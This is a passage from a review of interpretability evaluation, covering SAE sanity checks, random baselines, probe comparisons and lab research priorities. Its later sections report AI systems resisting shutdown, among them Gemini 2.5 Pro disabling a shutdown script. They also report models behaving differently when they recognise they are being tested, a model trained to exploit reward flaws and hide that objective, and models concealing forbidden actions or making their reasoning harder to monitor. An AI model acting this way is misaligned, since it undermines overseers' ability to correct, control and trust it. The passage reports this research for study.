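Heap and colleagues repeated the control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, citing Adebayo and colleagues for the idea. They compared the trained models with three random versions. One had the weights from before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers matching each matrix's mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the word embeddings. In a separate control, they kept the trained weights but gave the model fresh random noise in place of every token.

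They trained TopK SAEs on each version and scored 100 features from each SAE with fuzzing, a test that takes less compute. In this test, a language model sees passages with certain tokens marked and uses the feature's description to judge whether the marks are in the right places.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the noise control was near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, consistent with the earlier result for one-layer transformers. Checking the method on a small model would therefore have given someone good reason to trust scores that were misleading on a large model.

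Heap and colleagues then used entropy to measure how many different tokens each feature responded to. A feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of two bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. The trained models therefore had different features, but the automated scores did not reflect this, because a description such as "the word *nature*" can be accurate and score highly even if the network has learned nothing.

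A short calculation suggests why random networks give an SAE something to find. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of feature directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros. After multiplication by any weight matrix $W$, it becomes

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a sparse sum of new directions with the same strengths. Words are already sparse, since most are absent from any given position, and random weights largely preserve that. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they did not settle which effect explains the results for transformers.

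The input alone can make a random network look meaningful, as Zhang and Bowman had found with probes and Yona and Greenfeld had argued about saliency maps. Chess provides a better test, and in 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to anything sparse in the input.

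Heap and colleagues explicitly did not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The newer title identifies the metrics as the problem, which is closer to what the experiments support.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their title echoes the 2018 paper on saliency maps, which they do not cite, though they do cite Heap and colleagues, who cite it. By 2026 the phrase "sanity checks" was apparently familiar enough to use without citing its source.

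They tested three restricted SAEs. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, called "soft-frozen", each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder was frozen, so each feature's response to the text came from a random projection, and only its threshold was learned.

In their headline comparison, fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 for interpretability and the restricted ones 0.87. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 for probing, which tests whether a single feature can detect a concept such as sentiment, and 0.72 and 0.73 for editing, which tests whether swapping features can change one fact about a city without changing others. However, the comparison uses whichever restricted version did best on each measure. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer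 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matched the trained SAE on every measure. The differences also look small partly because the baseline for both probing and editing is about 0.5 rather than zero. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the frozen decoder's editing score was only about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

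The same arithmetic makes the editing test look worse. The test barely separates a working SAE from a broken one, so it cannot support strong claims about either. In Llama 3 8B, one restricted SAE explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, while the trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527.

Korznikov and colleagues' statistical tests are also less one-sided than the paper's headline result. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three runs per version, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two SAEs perform equally well.

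### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

The soft-frozen SAE came closest to the trained one, scoring 0.88 for interpretability in the BatchTopK design. Korznikov and colleagues took this as evidence that SAEs can do well on standard tests even when their directions stay nearly random. They calculated that an arbitrary true feature had a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 directions.

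But that calculation only rules out an exact match. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $r$ and training can choose it freely. A true feature will almost certainly be nearly at right angles to $r$, so $d$ can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 activations at this layer, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. So a "soft-frozen" direction can still learn a good deal.

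A tighter limit gives a fairer picture. When the cosine must be at least 0.95, the learned part can be at most 0.31. Under this limit, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the tests do not require accurate directions.

Their results are less informative about interpretability scores, which depend on when a feature is active and therefore on the encoder. Both versions with restricted decoders had fully trained encoders. Only the version with a frozen encoder had random feature responses, and about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Even at 30%, a few selected examples could make random features look meaningful, much as readers had found patterns along random directions in BERT.

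### When the true features are known

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

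When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, whereas TopK recovered 99.9%. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This is stronger evidence than the frozen SAEs provide, because the correct features are known. It shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features, but not that SAEs in general cannot find them, since TopK did much better under the same conditions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's stricter limit on how many features can be active for each input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. But on Gemma 2 2B, restricted versions of TopK again came close to the trained one, so its advantage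 on artificial data may not carry over to language models. The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike concepts in text.

### Features that change from run to run

If an SAE found a model's true features, a second SAE with different random starting weights should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported the opposite in a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

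Earlier evidence had been more encouraging. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different random starting points, trained an SAE on each, and matched every feature in one SAE with the most similar feature in the other. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Features were more reproducible than neurons, but many had no close counterpart.

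Agreement between runs is also not enough on its own. When Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model, more than half of the features were extremely rare, and almost all of these shared nearly the same encoder direction. The same direction appeared with different random seeds, but Nanda could not work out what it meant.

A feature can also stop activating when someone rewords the text. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that was active on one text stayed active on a paraphrase. In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, raising $k$, the number of active features allowed, from 32 to 128 lowered this rate for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction improved. Rare features often barely make the top $k$, so a small change in wording can push them out.

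Huang and colleagues accept that some rare features may represent the wording itself, in which case they should change when the wording does. For features that represent something else, the finding resembles the fragility of saliency maps that Ghorbani and colleagues had reported. In both cases, a researcher could base an explanation on something that a harmless change to the input would alter.

### Testing a whole analysis against random networks

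*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats these results as cases of a wider statistical problem. Its opening example uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 film reviews. Testing many summaries of the model's activations for a correlation with sentiment produced several "significant" results. Chance can explain these, since 200 such tests on pure noise would produce about ten p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper deliberately omits the standard correction for multiple tests, to reproduce the mistake in the original salmon study.

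A linear probe on the random model also predicted sentiment better than chance, and correcting for the number of tests does not solve that problem. The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

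The paper compared BERT with 100 random versions of it. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Part-of-speech probes did significantly better only on the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because the test measures what training added to the information already available from the words. In a Pythia model, probes for the locations of places did significantly better on the final layers than on versions with random layers on top of the trained word embeddings.

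Such controls often take little extra work because researchers can reuse the same analysis, but with SAEs they must train a new one for each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor per SAE, so 20 random networks would take about 240 hours. This may be one reason published comparisons use only a few random networks.

*Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail, and research on SAEs has examples of each:

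| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the data, settings or random seed | SAEs with different starting weights learn different features |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation allowed fits poorly | SAEs limited to random directions explain 57% of the variance |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Four SAE designs explain 71% of the variance with very different features |
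| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement is about something else | High description scores count as evidence of learned computation |

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and traces it to two causes. Underspecification means the evidence allows too many explanations, as with the strengths (0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 1) in the three-feature example. It mainly affects SAEs, probes and attribution, and the sparsity penalty is one way to reduce it. Overdetermination means the network itself has several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods.

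The paper's example of overdetermination is an OR gate whose components, A and B, both copy an input $X$, so a circuit with only A or only B reproduces its behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them, because they are the same size. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while $X$ is 0, the real network outputs 1 and the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both components remains. The researcher knows where the two mechanisms are in this example, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions would tell them apart.

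## Testing whether explanations are useful, 2017–2026

A comparison with random networks can show that an explanation is empty, but it can't show that a sound one helps anyone. In 2017, XAI researchers proposed testing directly whether explanations help. Some leading mechanistic interpretability researchers made such tests a priority about eight years later, after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

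### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or every way a lender's model might discriminate. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought an explanation was unnecessary where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where people have already tested a system thoroughly in use.

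So an explanation should help somebody with the part of the problem that nobody could specify. The most direct test is to give explanations to the people who would use them, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measure whether those people do their jobs better. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this application-grounded evaluation and wanted explanations written by people as a baseline.

Human-grounded evaluation takes less time and money because ordinary people do a simplified task. They might predict the model's output (forward simulation) or say what change to the input would alter that output (counterfactual simulation).

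Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal score, such as the number of variables in an explanation, as a proxy for the explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model being evaluated, but they also allowed it for immature methods and where such experiments would be unethical. An SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity are scores of this kind, and researchers spent much of 2024 improving them without knowing whether the scores predicted anything useful.

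### Can people predict the model?

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran both simulation tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), using one classifier for film reviews and another that predicted people's income from a table of personal data. They tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input, and a method that explains a prediction by showing similar training examples.

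The experiment's design matters more than its choice of methods. An explanation can reveal the model's prediction for the input it explains, for example by highlighting the word "terrible". In the forward test, participants therefore studied examples with explanations, then predicted the model's outputs for new inputs without them. In the counterfactual test, they saw the explanation for one input and predicted the model's output for an edited version of it. Hase and Bansal compared each result with the same participants' accuracy before they saw any explanations.

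They also balanced the model's right and wrong predictions. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores the explanation and judges the review correctly will match the classifier 90% of the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, that strategy works only half the time.

Few explanations clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, and the similar examples helped in the counterfactual test. The study was too small to rule out modest benefits from the others. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it had helped them, much as confidence had not predicted accuracy in the TCAV study.

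Hase and Bansal later co-wrote the study of causal tracing and editing, which again tested whether an explanation predicted something else a user would care about.

### Finding planted faults

Researchers can also break a model on purpose and see whether an explanation reveals the fault. Julius Adebayo, Been Kim and colleagues did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), using faults in the training data, the weights and the test images. Attribution maps could reveal that a classifier of birds and dogs relied on the backgrounds, but they did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. As the 2018 sanity checks had suggested, maps from methods such as guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers.

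In the same work, 54 people looked at a dog classifier's predictions and attribution maps and judged whether it was fit to sell. They mostly failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied instead on whether the predicted breeds were right. A map may therefore contain evidence of a fault that its users don't notice.

The researchers in the background test also had the advantage of knowing what to look for. Adebayo, Kim and colleagues removed that advantage in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to rely on an artificial signal in the images, such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background, and assessed the explanations from the position of a user who did not know what the signal was. Attribution, concept vectors and rankings of influential training examples were all ineffective, especially for the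 blur, which has no specific location to highlight. Attribution maps also falsely indicated that models relied on the signal when they did not.

In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues built a benchmark and used it to test whether interpretability tools could help people find faults in a model. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, each of which made the classifier give a chosen wrong label whenever a trigger appeared. The task was to find the triggers, which were small patches such as a smiley face, textures covering the whole image, or ordinary objects such as forks.

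Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger. This made the task unrealistically easy, because someone who has such images is already partway to finding the trojan. The methods still often failed to highlight the trigger. They also tested tools that generate images from the network, so the user doesn't need an example of the trigger. These tools could help people find trojans, but none found every trojan reliably.

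Planting a fault in a model gives researchers a known right answer to check explanations against, which they rarely have otherwise. But the planted fault, a trojan, is a simple rule added late in training, and faults that arise naturally may be more diffuse. Failing the benchmark is therefore more informative than passing it, because a method that finds trojans may still miss natural faults.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

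SAE researchers mostly postponed tests of this kind. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most studies had instead measured either reconstruction error or how well the language model predicted text when it ran on the reconstructed activations. The post accompanied *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), which compared how well SAEs and ordinary classifiers detect concepts in activations.

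Kantamneni and colleagues chose four conditions that ought to favour SAEs: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. If SAE features correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need less data and be more robust. On average, logistic regression on the raw activations did better than the SAE-based classifiers in all four conditions.

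SAE probes outperformed the other methods on some datasets, so the researchers tested whether adding them to a collection of probes would help. A procedure chose the best probe for each dataset, with and without SAE probes among the options. Adding the SAE probes brought no consistent gain. This is a fairer test than comparing single methods, because a method can be worse on average and still be useful.

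Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025 on the more practical task of detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, texts designed to defeat a model's safety training, and the test set used jailbreaks that were absent from the training set. Others contained a harmful request inside a harmless one, such as a question about how many words the harmful request had.

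A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit its training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

To find out why, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe also did worse on the new prompts than one using the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information. They also considered that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, the SAE might be working as intended, and the linear probe might be combining many other concepts.

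The SAE features did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets. The team removed those differences before running the comparison. Smith and colleagues pointed out that this may have helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* had found that simpler methods could expose such problems too.

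They also found that the usual interpretability score can overstate how interpretable an SAE is, because it averages over features without weighting them by how often each is active. Suppose an SAE has 990 features that score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, and 10 that score 0.1 and are each active on 20%. The average score is 0.89, but weighting by activation frequency lowers it to 0.36, so most of the feature activations a user would see on a typical piece of text would be hard to interpret.

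Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAE research, citing its own results and other studies in which SAEs had failed at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The steering result came from AxBench. The findings were not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies. But the two had spent much of the previous year developing SAEs, so they had little reason to want a negative result. By early 2026, Korznikov and colleagues were citing the growing number of such failures as a reason to test SAEs against random baselines.

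### Choosing the task before the method

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this reasoning to the team's whole programme, announcing a move away from complete reverse-engineering. The team would instead choose a problem relevant to the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable proxy task on current models, and try the simplest methods before building new ones.

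Its main example came from Anthropic. In alignment tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat a vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

The meaning of the 8% figure depends on what the subtracted vector represents. If the vector also encodes something related to good behaviour, subtracting it could cause misbehaviour that would never have occurred in real use. Google DeepMind doubted this but listed it as a confounder to check. TCAV had the same problem with entangled concepts. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so a researcher who picked the vector that caused the most misbehaviour would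 be selecting for that result.

Lindsey was therefore wary of letting a measurable task guide the research. According to Google DeepMind's team, he preferred to explore a strange behaviour freely and use such a task as a final check. The team accepted that this had worked well at Anthropic, which had early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue. But it recommended that most researchers explore for about two weeks and then look for a way to test their findings.

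Sometimes the simplest method required no access to the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, Google DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. They added a sentence to the prompt giving shutdown priority, and the model always complied. Much as with a minimal pair, they changed one thing and observed the output. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

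### Searching for a hidden objective

SAEs have done better when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

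This is close to application-grounded evaluation, because experts did a simplified version of a job they might one day have to do. But it doesn't isolate the value of interpretability, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights. Google DeepMind also noted that the data contained a small share of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions were essentially elaborate text searches, which might not work on a model that had acquired its goal in another way.

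Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the task to an AI agent with similar tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that sent the model a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent. Adebayo and colleagues saw something similar in 2020, when people ignored the maps and looked at the predictions.

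### Has reverse-engineering paid off?

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that mechanistic interpretability has not proved useful. Their theoretical argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Such an explanation fits in about a paragraph, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, nobody would have needed such a large model.

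This is a good argument against expecting a complete and simple account of a whole model. It is a weaker argument against trying to explain a single behaviour, since the confusion over Gemini's instructions could be explained in a paragraph, and that explanation suggested a fix that worked. But the model that still resisted shutdown is the kind of exception Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind.

Hendrycks and Hiscott described the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". Their examples included saliency maps that changed little under randomisation, the misleading neurons in BERT, and a 2023 analysis of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. That analysis took months and found components involved in answering multiple-choice questions, but those components explained less when the format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended studying patterns across whole layers,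 as in representation engineering.

The list is somewhat unfair to mechanistic interpretability, whose founders had turned away from saliency maps. Hendrycks also had a stake in the alternative because he co-authored *Representation Engineering*. But later events partly support the recommendation. The clearest practical successes, the probes that Google deployed in Gemini and the vector for test awareness, use directions across a layer and work without anyone knowing the model's algorithm. However, they also count against the claim that studying internals has produced nothing.

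Defenders of basic research reply that its benefits are hard to foresee. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader imagined Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world and limit themselves to plans that would work within ten years. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers were making steady progress towards simpler circuits that passed stricter tests. Members of Google DeepMind's team disagreed about how much undirected work to support, but agreed that part of the field should continue it.

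The example of Newton isn't enough to decide how to divide a research budget, because it leaves out the open-ended programmes that failed. A more modest defence of exploration is that it has already produced testable results. While studying hallucinations with SAEs, researchers found features they hadn't been looking for, which were active when a model recognised the person or place in a question. Changing these features made the model invent answers about people or places it didn't recognise, or decline questions it could have answered.

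The case for examining models' internals has also grown stronger since 2025, when reading a model's written reasoning was often enough. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write down less of their reasoning, simple methods that depend on reading it will miss more.

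Anthropic's team has long been the best-known advocate of breaking models into understandable parts, but it has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey says its priorities shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its researchers now investigate why models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks or tried to conceal forbidden actions, and they develop monitors for misbehaviour that never appears in a model's written reasoning. The team still does basic science, with more attention to how models think and generalise at a higher level than individual components.

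### Old advice or new disappointment?

Both laboratories attribute the change mainly to their own experience, and neither suggests that a paper from 2017 prompted it. Google DeepMind cites disappointing progress and newer models with more interesting behaviour, and says its SAE work would have gone faster if it had measured success on practical tasks from the start. Lindsey cites incidents involving Anthropic's models and the decline of readable reasoning.

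Google DeepMind's team said that its ideas were not unique and thanked people who had made the same points before, including Been Kim, Stephen Casper and Christopher Potts. Kim and Casper had each called for practical tests and then helped to run some. But the newer researchers seem to have acted on the earlier advice only after their own results had confirmed it.

The word "proxy" has almost reversed its meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim used it for a formal score that researchers used instead of testing an explanation on a task with people. Google DeepMind's team uses "proxy task" for a practical test on a current model that stands in for a problem with a future one. These tasks replace formal scores such as reconstruction error. In many of the newer tests, such as detecting harmful prompts, no person reads an explanation, so the tests can show that a method works without showing that anyone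 understands the model better.
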